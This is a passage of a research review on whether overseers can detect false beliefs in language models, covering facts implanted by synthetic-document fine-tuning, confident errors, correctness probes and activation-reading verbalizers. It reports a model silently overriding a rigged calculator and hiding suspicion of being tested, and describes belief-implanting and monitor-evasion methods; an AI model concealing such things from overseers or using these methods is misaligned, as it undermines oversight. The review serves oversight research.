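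Even if a falsehood looks like knowledge, the training that implanted it may leave detectable traces elsewhere in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces in 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents.

They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through each model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two versions' activations at a middle layer across the samples. They interpreted these differences both by finding the words they made most likely and by adding them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text.

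For a small model trained on false cake facts, the top word was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced a scientific-sounding method for baking cakes.

They also gave these results to GPT-5, which acted as an investigator and could question both versions of a model. GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well. On the cake model, it correctly inferred that the model had been trained in technical cookery but scored only three out of five.

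The method finds the subject of the training but does not show that a claim is false. Slocum and colleagues saw the same limitation when they questioned models directly. Asking about "surprising beliefs" often brought out the implanted claim. But when they told a model that it had recently learned something, it mentioned the claim about equally often whether they described that information as true or false.

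These traces also weaken easily. Minder and colleagues mostly removed them by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, although this sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well. Models trained with Slocum and colleagues' recipe, which uses web pages and a marker, were almost unable to name what they had learned but largely kept the belief. So someone may have altered a record even if there are no traces.

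The method compares a model with an earlier version of itself, which also makes it harder for an overseer to use on errors from original training. If the model learned a wrong date somewhere in trillions of tokens, there would be no convenient version from just before the mistake, and the date would be a tiny part of what changed between versions.

### Beliefs that last as long as the prompt

A model's false beliefs can come from its prompt as well as its weights. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted beliefs were shallow, but Smith and colleagues saw a prompt that appeared to change what Gemini believed about its own identity. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to treat prompted claims as knowledge.

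Their method trains a model on synthetic documents about many different false claims. Each document follows a labelled slot containing its claim, and the model learns to continue the text as if that claim were true. The researchers can then put a claim the model wasn't trained on in the slot and question the model normally. They count a response as showing belief only if it relies on the claim and never cites the prompt as its source.

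On simple questions about new claims, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On some indirect questions, the trained model did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on the individual claim. But it gave up its claims more often than those models did when a user asked whether it was sure and then insisted that authoritative references contradicted it.

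Sutradhar and Roger also used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the model's middle layers into the words they make more likely later on. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in the lens's output. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the slot held a false claim than when the prompt was empty. In the trained model, they appeared no more often with a false claim than with a true one.

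That fits with belief, but it is negative evidence, since the model might represent the claim as false in a form that does not lead to those words. A further round of training also rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt in its answer or reasoning. This raised some belief scores, but the researchers point out that it trained the model directly against their main measure, which makes the scores harder to trust.

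With suitable training settings, the model's belief stayed at its original level when the slot was empty. The true record was still in the weights, so an overseer who suspected the right piece of text could recover the record by deleting that text and asking again.

### How closely implants resemble ordinary errors

A model learns implanted falsehoods in much the same way as its other knowledge, so they are better stand-ins for ordinary errors than false statements it makes when told to lie or play a character. They still differ from ordinary errors, in ways that could make the truth either easier or harder to recover.

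False beliefs implanted on purpose come from far more concentrated training than ordinary errors do. A model might learn a wrong date for a bridge from a few dozen pages scattered among text on other subjects. The cake model's training ended with 40,000 consistent documents on one subject. Such concentrated training could make an implanted belief unusually hard to change, and it can also cause damage that a stray error would not. Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning on documents about a single false claim made models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, and that training on many claims largely avoided the problem.

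The new belief may also not fit well with the model's other knowledge. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes to track the effects on other beliefs. In a model with three billion weights, related beliefs shifted as expected, but unrelated ones shifted too, which they should not have. In a model with eight billion weights, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones did not always shift. An error that a model learned gradually, alongside everything connected with it, might fit in better and be harder to notice.

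Most implants also have to override a fact the model had already learned, which may be why some were detectable. The cake model, for example, was trained on many recipes giving 350°F. A model that learned only the wrong date for the bridge never had the right one, so its closest counterparts among the 24 claims are false reports of events after the cutoff, which the stricter probe always missed. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events for this grade, which often made the false versions more plausible to the model from the start. This makes the match imperfect, but a wrong opening year for a small bridge is also plausible.

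These experiments probably overstate how easily an overseer could detect errors that models pick up by themselves. The probe found falsehoods best when they were absurd, when it had similar examples to learn from and when the documents had a distinctive tone. None of these conditions holds for a plausible error from an ordinary website. Such errors could still be easier to catch in another way, because a model that has seen a wrong date only a few times may have learned it less firmly than the cake model learned 450°F, and that weakness might show in its activations or its answers.

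## Ordinary errors that models make with confidence

Most of the false answers that models give are mistakes nobody planted, and their wording does little to show that they are false. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on Apple devices. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, and a classifier that used only what a user can see could not reliably pick out the confident errors (AUROC 0.55).

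### The claim that models know more than they show

Much of the hope for detecting these errors from activations comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). The team let four models with seven or eight billion weights answer questions freely, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. Earlier probes had often used the activations at the last token of a reply, but these used the activations at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, this change raised the AUROC for one Mistral model from 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

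They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, mainly those where the model showed no preference for the right answer. In these cases the activations distinguished a right answer from wrong ones that the model gave at least as often, which is good evidence of a withheld truth.

But a probe cannot select a right answer that appears in none of the 30 samples. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than the output probabilities.

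### Errors that never vary

An obvious way to catch a model guessing is to ask it the same question again. A model with no record of when the town's bridge opened might answer 1931, then 1924, then 1908. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that this check misses. They had a model answer each question once by always picking the most probable next token, then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called a wrong first answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples matched it in meaning, and an inconsistent error if any differed.

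They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between one billion and 72 billion weights, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

To compare detection fairly, Tan and colleagues built a separate test for each kind of error, with the same number of errors in both and as many correct answers as errors. These are the ranges of AUROC across four models with seven to 14 billion weights and both sets of questions:

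| Detection method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

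*Semantic entropy* measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. It collapses here almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors that don't vary across samples but let the correct answers vary. As a result, the errors often look more certain than the correct answers.

The probes did worse on self-consistent errors in every comparison but stayed well above chance. Some of that success may come from the same selection, because a probe trained on labels can learn that slight uncertainty is a sign of a correct answer on this test. For the Mistral model on science questions, reversing semantic entropy would have given an AUROC of 0.64.

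The drop matters more in practice than it appears to. Probes trained on the same set of questions averaged 0.81 on self-consistent errors and 0.91 on inconsistent ones. If scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct answers would catch about 73% of the inconsistent errors but only 48% of the self-consistent ones. At that threshold, an overseer with 950 correct answers and 50 self-consistent errors would have to check 119 flagged answers to find 24 of the errors, and would miss the other 26.

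Tan and colleagues suspect that these errors come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases that later training introduces, but they did not test either idea. They improved detection by adding a probe on a second model. Repetition alone doesn't show that the model recorded the truth incorrectly, because a model that has learned to agree with its users could give the same wrong answer 16 times despite having recorded the right one.

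One might hope that a model which reasons before it answers would break the pattern. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on and off, so the weights were identical. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, agree:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

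Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular answer a. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them "12" and two of them "15", then C = (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4) = 0.4. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13, across five benchmarks that were mostly mathematics and science. It also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct, from 37% to 14%. The models therefore made fewer errors, but asking again was a less effective way to catch them.

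### Obama and Chicago

While Tan and colleagues sorted errors by how they look from outside, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted them by how the model produces them. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this association to say that Obama studied in Chicago, which they count as correct (he taught there but studied elsewhere), or to say wrongly that he was born there. By contrast, a model that says a little-known person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is not drawing on anything it has learned about her.

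The two kinds of error should leave different traces inside the model, and the researchers separated them as follows:

1. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.
2. For each wrong answer, they blocked *attention* from the person's name. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one token to another, so the rest of the computation could no longer draw on the name.
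3. They measured how far this shifted the model's probabilities for the next word, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. If the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, they called the error *associated*. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*.

LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then trained detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, with these AUROCs for LLaMA:

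| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| How often people view the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. Part of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers results from the researchers' use of attention to define the groups. But they found the same resemblance when they disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token, which they had not used to define the groups.

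An unassociated error looks like a missing record, and a probe can predict it quite reliably. The last row of the table makes this less impressive, since page views contain no information about the model and predict these errors nearly as well. Associated errors have more varied causes. The model may have learned a false birthplace, or it may have recorded the right one but given a more strongly associated answer, as with the town whose name kept appearing beside the year of its fire. Blocking attention cannot distinguish these cases, because the answer depends on the name in both.

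The worst problem for an overseer is that associated errors are more common in answers about well-known people. LLaMA's answers about the least-viewed people were 94% unassociated errors and only 1% associated ones. For the most-viewed people, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones. At one threshold, a detector for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers, while a detector for associated errors caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%. On 100 answers about well-known people, the second detector would catch roughly eight of the 14 associated errors and wrongly flag 17 of the 52 correct answers. The lack of a flag is therefore weak reassurance about the people users are most likely to ask about.

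Teaching the model to say "I don't know" also works less well for associated errors. After LLaMA was trained to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

### Correctness and self-judgement

A probe that predicts correct answers might also be reading the model's own verdict on its answer, which is only correlated with correctness. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, when asked to check its answers to trivia questions, confirmed 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the incorrect ones. A probe that read only this verdict, and read it perfectly, would have an AUROC of 0.65 for correctness and would classify 68% of the incorrect answers as correct.

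Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the verdict and the facts disagree. Four models each gave eight answers per question, to maths problems and to questions about which actor played a part in a film. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, took one of each, and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" A pair stayed in the study only if the model was fairly sure about both, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. This gives four groups:

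| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

If a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then, when asked to judge that answer, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86, the answer belongs to group C. The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model is asked to judge it.

Write μ for the average activations of a group. Lu defines three directions:

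- W_mix = μ_A − μ_D
- W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2
- W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_meta compares endorsed answers with rejected ones, giving correct and wrong answers equal weight. W_truth compares correct answers with wrong ones, giving endorsed and rejected answers equal weight. Adding the two gives W_mix, the direction a researcher would find by comparing only endorsed correct answers with rejected wrong ones.

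A toy example shows how W_mix can mislead. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for endorsed answers and 0 for rejected ones. Then μ_A = (1, 2), μ_B = (1, 0), μ_C = (0, 2) and μ_D = (0, 0), so W_mix = (1, 2). On W_mix, a correct but rejected answer scores 1×1 + 0×2 = 1, and a wrong but endorsed answer scores 0×1 + 2×2 = 4. The probe separates A from D perfectly but scores the wrong answer higher when correctness and endorsement conflict.

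Researchers usually train probes on correctness labels alone, so Lu also tested Marks and Tegmark's method, which takes the difference between the average representations of correct and wrong answers. For all four models, Lu fitted this probe on maths and tested it on films, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. A probe that followed correctness would have scored below 0.5. A probe trained on correctness labels can pick up the model's self-judgement because the two overlap. In the maths data for Qwen2.5-7B, the model endorsed 93% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

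Separating the directions did not make the correctness signal work. In all eight tests on the other subject, W_meta predicted the model's verdict (0.572 to 0.928), but W_truth ranked the conflicting answers the wrong way round (0.167 to 0.441). Even on new questions from the subject it was fitted on, W_truth worked only for Llama 3.1 8B on maths, where it reached 0.693.

These are hard cases by design, and Lu doesn't claim that they are typical. The filters reduced 17,856 film questions to 912 pairs for Qwen2.5-7B. The models have at most 14 billion weights, and the directions are simple differences of averages, so a more flexible probe or a larger model might behave differently. The sample also leaves out every question that a model always gets wrong, because each pair needs one right answer. Those are the strictest kind of self-consistent error, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation,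 though a natural one.

### Where probes still beat confidence

All three studies also contain some contrary evidence. The probes of Tan and colleagues never fell to chance on self-consistent errors, and the best probe for associated errors reached 0.69. When Lu compared answers from all four groups, holding both the question and the model's verdict fixed, correct answers scored somewhat higher along W_truth in every test. Self-judgement had the larger effect each time, and in six of the eight tests the advantage of correct answers was smaller among answers the model endorsed. The representations do seem to carry some information about correctness beyond the model's own verdict, but this signal is weakest for answers the model endorses, where an overseer needs it.

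The most favourable result comes from an appendix to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which is mainly about mistakes that two models share. The researchers gave 15 models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, true and false claims from five datasets. For each model, they kept the half of the claims on which its yes-or-no answer was most confident. They then compared how well a probe and the model's own confidence ranked these claims by truth.

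On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat popular misconceptions, the probe had a higher AUROC for all 15 models. Its median advantage was 0.18 when Gorbett and colleagues built it from averages and 0.30 when they used logistic regression. The models were wrong on 39% of the items they answered confidently, so there were many errors for a probe to detect. The advantage with the two methods ranged from 0.03 and 0.06 for the 405-billion-weight Llama to 0.36 and 0.44 for a Gemma model with 31 billion weights.

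On three other datasets, which cover film reviews, reading comprehension and whether one text implies another, the probe's median advantage was between 0.01 and 0.12. The models were usually right when they were confident on these datasets, so the probe had less to add. Gorbett and colleagues note that they compared rankings, not final verdicts. They also switched off reasoning in the six models that offer it, so "confident" here describes an immediate one-word answer. Some of those models might have corrected themselves with reasoning on.

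In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) let models reason before answering. On maths problems, a small Qwen model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when its reasoning led to a wrong answer and 4.87 when it led to a right one. A probe on the model's activations distinguished wrong from right cases with an AUROC of 0.95. After only the first reasoning step, the probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step.

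The warning did not help the model do better. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose among 12 attempts, the Qwen model got 62% of problems right, compared with 75% for a simple majority vote. Pushing the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by a few points at most. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) found something similar in a model that solves Sudoku by filling in blanks in any order. The model's activations revealed wrong digits better than its confidence did, but when the researchers reopened every wrong cell in 77 failed puzzles, the model repaired only six of the puzzles.

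### What the remaining signal could be

Some confident errors may be withheld truths, where the model has recorded enough of the right answer for a probe to detect. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers from models that had the relevant knowledge, and found that the models gave between 9% and 43% of these answers with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a Claude model chose between two candidate answers to questions about scientists. For 76% of the questions, it correctly answered both of the simpler questions on which the choice depended, but it still chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. If a set of confident errors includes many like these, a probe can beat chance on the whole set without detecting the right answer in the errors that come from a distorted record.

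A probe may also respond to the question rather than the answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes more mistakes in history than in other subjects. A detector can score well by flagging history questions, but it will then also flag a question about Lincoln that the model answers correctly. Wikipedia page views play much the same role in the study by Cheang and colleagues.

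Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations help a detector that already has the text of the question and answer, the output probabilities and the agreement between samples. When models had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004. There was little room for improvement because the identifier alone gave 0.98 for one model. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was about 0.039 for a Llama model when the detector also had the model's full response. Activations therefore add some information, but a high score for a probe used alone greatly exaggerates how much.

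The third candidate is the researcher. Poorly built benchmarks can give the answer away through wording, and *PARALLAX* (2026) criticises one popular test for placing the correct and the invented answer in the same prompt. Careful labels can also supply the answer, in a subtler way. A model may represent a claim about swallowed chewing gum as folklore without representing it as false. A probe trained on labelled TruthfulQA claims can learn that folklore in this dataset is usually wrong, and will then outperform the model's own answers, even though the judgement came from the labels. Gorbett and colleagues kept all the answers to one question on the same side of the split between training and testing, which stops a probe from memorising a particular myth but not from learning what myths have in common. Such a probe could still give useful warnings about popular misconceptions, but not about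 a wrong date from a local history website.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes the influence of the topic, and some signal remains. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations added little across questions once the detector had a measure of difficulty, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues found that wrong attempts at a problem scored higher for error than right attempts at the same problem, clearly for three models and only slightly for a fourth. This control requires a question that the model sometimes gets right. If the correct date is 1913 and the model always says 1931, there is no right answer to compare. A researcher could write "1913" into the transcript and compare the activations, but the model would then be reading an answer it didn't produce, and the researcher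 would already have to know the date.

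## Whether the reading tool supplies the answer itself

Suppose a town's bridge opened in 1913, but a model has recorded the year as 1931. An overseer uses a second language model to read the first model's activations, and it outputs 1913. The second model may have learned that date from a 1913 newspaper in its own training data rather than recovered it from the activations. If so, the output provides no information about the first model, and the second model could just as easily have learned and output a false date.

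### Probes and control tasks

A probe knows nothing when its training starts, but the people who label its examples do, and it can learn the task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary had one of the 45 labels at random, so that "bridge" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. The activations cannot contain these invented labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

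selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it can learn almost any labelling, so its success is weaker evidence that ELMo's representations encode the grammar.

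Later researchers found faults in the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task suits a probe that only memorises, because the task gives "love" the same label everywhere, even though the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model as the probe. This probe scored 74% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite.

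Control tasks are still a standard baseline, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and researchers now adapt them to test for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it when copied into a direct answer. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the control probes by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

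These controls do not catch a probe that learns a real pattern but mislabels it, such as one trained on TruthfulQA's labels to treat folklore as false. It would do badly with random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Testing it on folklore that is true would expose the problem.

### Verbalizers and their own knowledge

A *verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It often starts as a copy of the *target*, the model under study. To train one, researchers might tell the target to talk like a pirate and save its activations as it answers a user. They insert the activations into the verbalizer's prompt, where words would normally go, and add a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They then train the verbalizer to give the right answer, which they know from their own instruction to the target.

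Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether a verbalizer's descriptions of activations contain anything beyond the input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge. They began with questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbalizer built on Llama 3 answered 64% correctly, as did the ordinary Llama model when given the text but no activations. For Ministral, the scores were 61% with activations and 68% without.

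The target and verbalizer had started as the same model, so these questions could not show whose knowledge produced an answer. Li and colleagues therefore gave the two models different knowledge:

1. They invented people and gave each one six attributes, including a country of origin, a favourite food and a favourite sport.
2. They trained the target on biographies of these people, and interviews with them, but did not train the verbalizer on them.
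3. They ran questions about each person through the target and asked the verbalizer to answer from the activations.

They made three versions of the facts. These are the average accuracies for Llama across the six attributes, including those for Patchscopes, an older method that inserts activations into a model without training it to read them:

| What the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
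|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the person's name | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Made-up names and made-up attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained verbalizer did best when it could guess someone's attributes from their name. When it read a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, unshuffled facts better than the ones the target had learned. (Patchscopes does better in the second row partly because it produces one answer per layer, and the researchers counted it as right if any of them was.)

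In a follow-up with made-up facts, both methods again scored zero. A linear probe averaged 25%, compared with 10% by chance, which means the activations contained some of the information. This time the researchers had also trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts, so a lack of knowledge cannot fully explain its failure.

A verbalizer that fills gaps from its own knowledge resembles a police interviewer who already believes the car was blue and hears "blue" in a vague answer. However, an interviewer's suggestive questions can also change what the witness remembers, while a verbalizer works from saved activations and leaves the target model unchanged. An overseer who distrusts one reading can therefore try a different reader on the same activations.

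### Activation oracles

Broader training can improve verbalizers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples, including yes-no questions about texts and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage. They repeated the test with invented people, using their own version of the shuffled facts and showing the target only "My name is" and the name. Accuracy on three open models was about 14%, compared with 5% without the broader training. Accuracy reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but the broader training made no clear difference there. The verbalizers had never trained on the biographies, so these results are some evidence that they can read facts from a target.

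However, the oracles often guess, and they have not learned to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked one for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases, so out of 100 cases the overseer would get about 18 right answers and one wrong one. Requiring agreement removes unstable guesses, but an oracle that had firmly learned 1913 in its own training could still give that date every time.

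### Natural language autoencoders

These methods need training questions whose answers researchers already know. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking whether a description can be turned back into the activation it describes:

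1. The researchers take one activation from a middle or late layer of the target.
2. A verbalizer reads the activation, but not the original text, and writes a short explanation.
3. A second model, the *reconstructor*, reads only this explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that bring the reconstruction closer to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

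The score is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15 and guessing the average gives 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not require readable English, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given snippets of text and prompted to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point. They acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness". Later training can remove some of what the summaries suggest. In the experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. That sentence disappeared from the explanations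 within 100 training steps, presumably because it did not help reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations were informative by giving them to a grader and asking it questions with checkable answers, such as which traits of a user the conversation implied. Scores on five such tests rose during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one test for Opus 4.6). The researchers note that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that explanations are informative, but don't show that they contain anything the text lacks.

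The explanations also contain many false statements. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% about details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in their explanations. One passage gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

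An unsupported claim could still describe something the target had inferred, and a wrong name could mean that the target had recorded the name wrongly. The explanation alone isn't enough to tell whether the target's record was distorted or the verbalizer made something up, although several different names for one man make it more likely that the verbalizer invented them.

### Corroborating the Opus 4.6 findings

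Anthropic used the explanations mainly as leads in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. References to Russian appeared in the explanations well before the reply began, and before any plausible cue in the message, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

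In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an answer, found a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was already active while the model read the question.

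The explanations also suggested that the model often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. Signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in ordinary use, tended to become rarer when the prompts were more realistic, and rose or fell when the researchers adjusted activations linked to being tested. These results support comparisons between situations, but don't show how strongly the model suspected a test in any one of them.

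### What good reconstruction guarantees

A reconstruction score compares the original activation with one rebuilt from a description, without using the facts being described. If the activation contains 1931, a description that says 1931 should reconstruct it better than one that says 1913, whichever date is correct. At best, a high score means that the description preserves what the activation contains, including any errors.

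Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in the systems that score AI answers. An autoencoder trained only on generic text sometimes named the study in its explanations, so the auditors could learn from them what the model had been taught, even though the study did not exist. However, the researchers had built the verbalizer, the part of the autoencoder that writes the explanations, from the model they were auditing, so it had the same implanted knowledge. Its explanations are therefore good evidence that the model had learned about the study, but weaker evidence that a particular activation contained that information.

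A high reconstruction score does not guarantee that a person will read the record correctly. Denamganaï (2026) proves this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* with a relabelling argument. Suppose the verbalizer writes "1913" when the representation encodes 1931, and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructions, and therefore the score, stay the same, but anyone who reads the explanation gets the wrong year.

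The score depends only loosely on what an explanation states. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared normal training with training that began from deliberately false summaries. Normal training reached a final score of 0.70, with 7.6% of claims plausible, while training from false summaries reached 0.68, with 0.7% plausible. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed one specific claim at a time and found that reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that affect reconstruction.

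Denamganaï also tested readers by mixing one true account of a conversation with similar accounts that had one or two altered claims. A language model that ranked the accounts using the explanations closed 12% of the gap between uninformed and perfect ranking for one target, and about 25% for another. With the transcript, it closed 92% to 100%. An activation oracle's answers did little better than the explanations, at 19%. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they seem to convey the conversation's general subject but lose the details an overseer would need to check a date.

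### Tracing an answer to its source

An overseer can use several checks to find out whether an answer came from the target or the reader:

1. Ask the reader the same question with the text but no activations. If it gives the same answer, it may have supplied that answer itself.
2. Use facts that only the target has learned, then repeat the reading on a copy of the target that never learned them. Correct answers should largely disappear.
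3. Substitute activations from a very similar input. Lek and colleagues give the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If the reader names the same lender both times, it has not read that detail.
4. Change the reader. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, reconstruction no longer depended much on false wording that the original pair had used as a private code, but it still depended on true claims.
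5. Edit the explanation, turn the edit into a change in the target's activations, and see whether its behaviour follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of a half-written poem, and about half the time the target changed its rhyme to match.

The first check has given mixed results. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the activations made information easier for a weaker model to use but did not necessarily add any.

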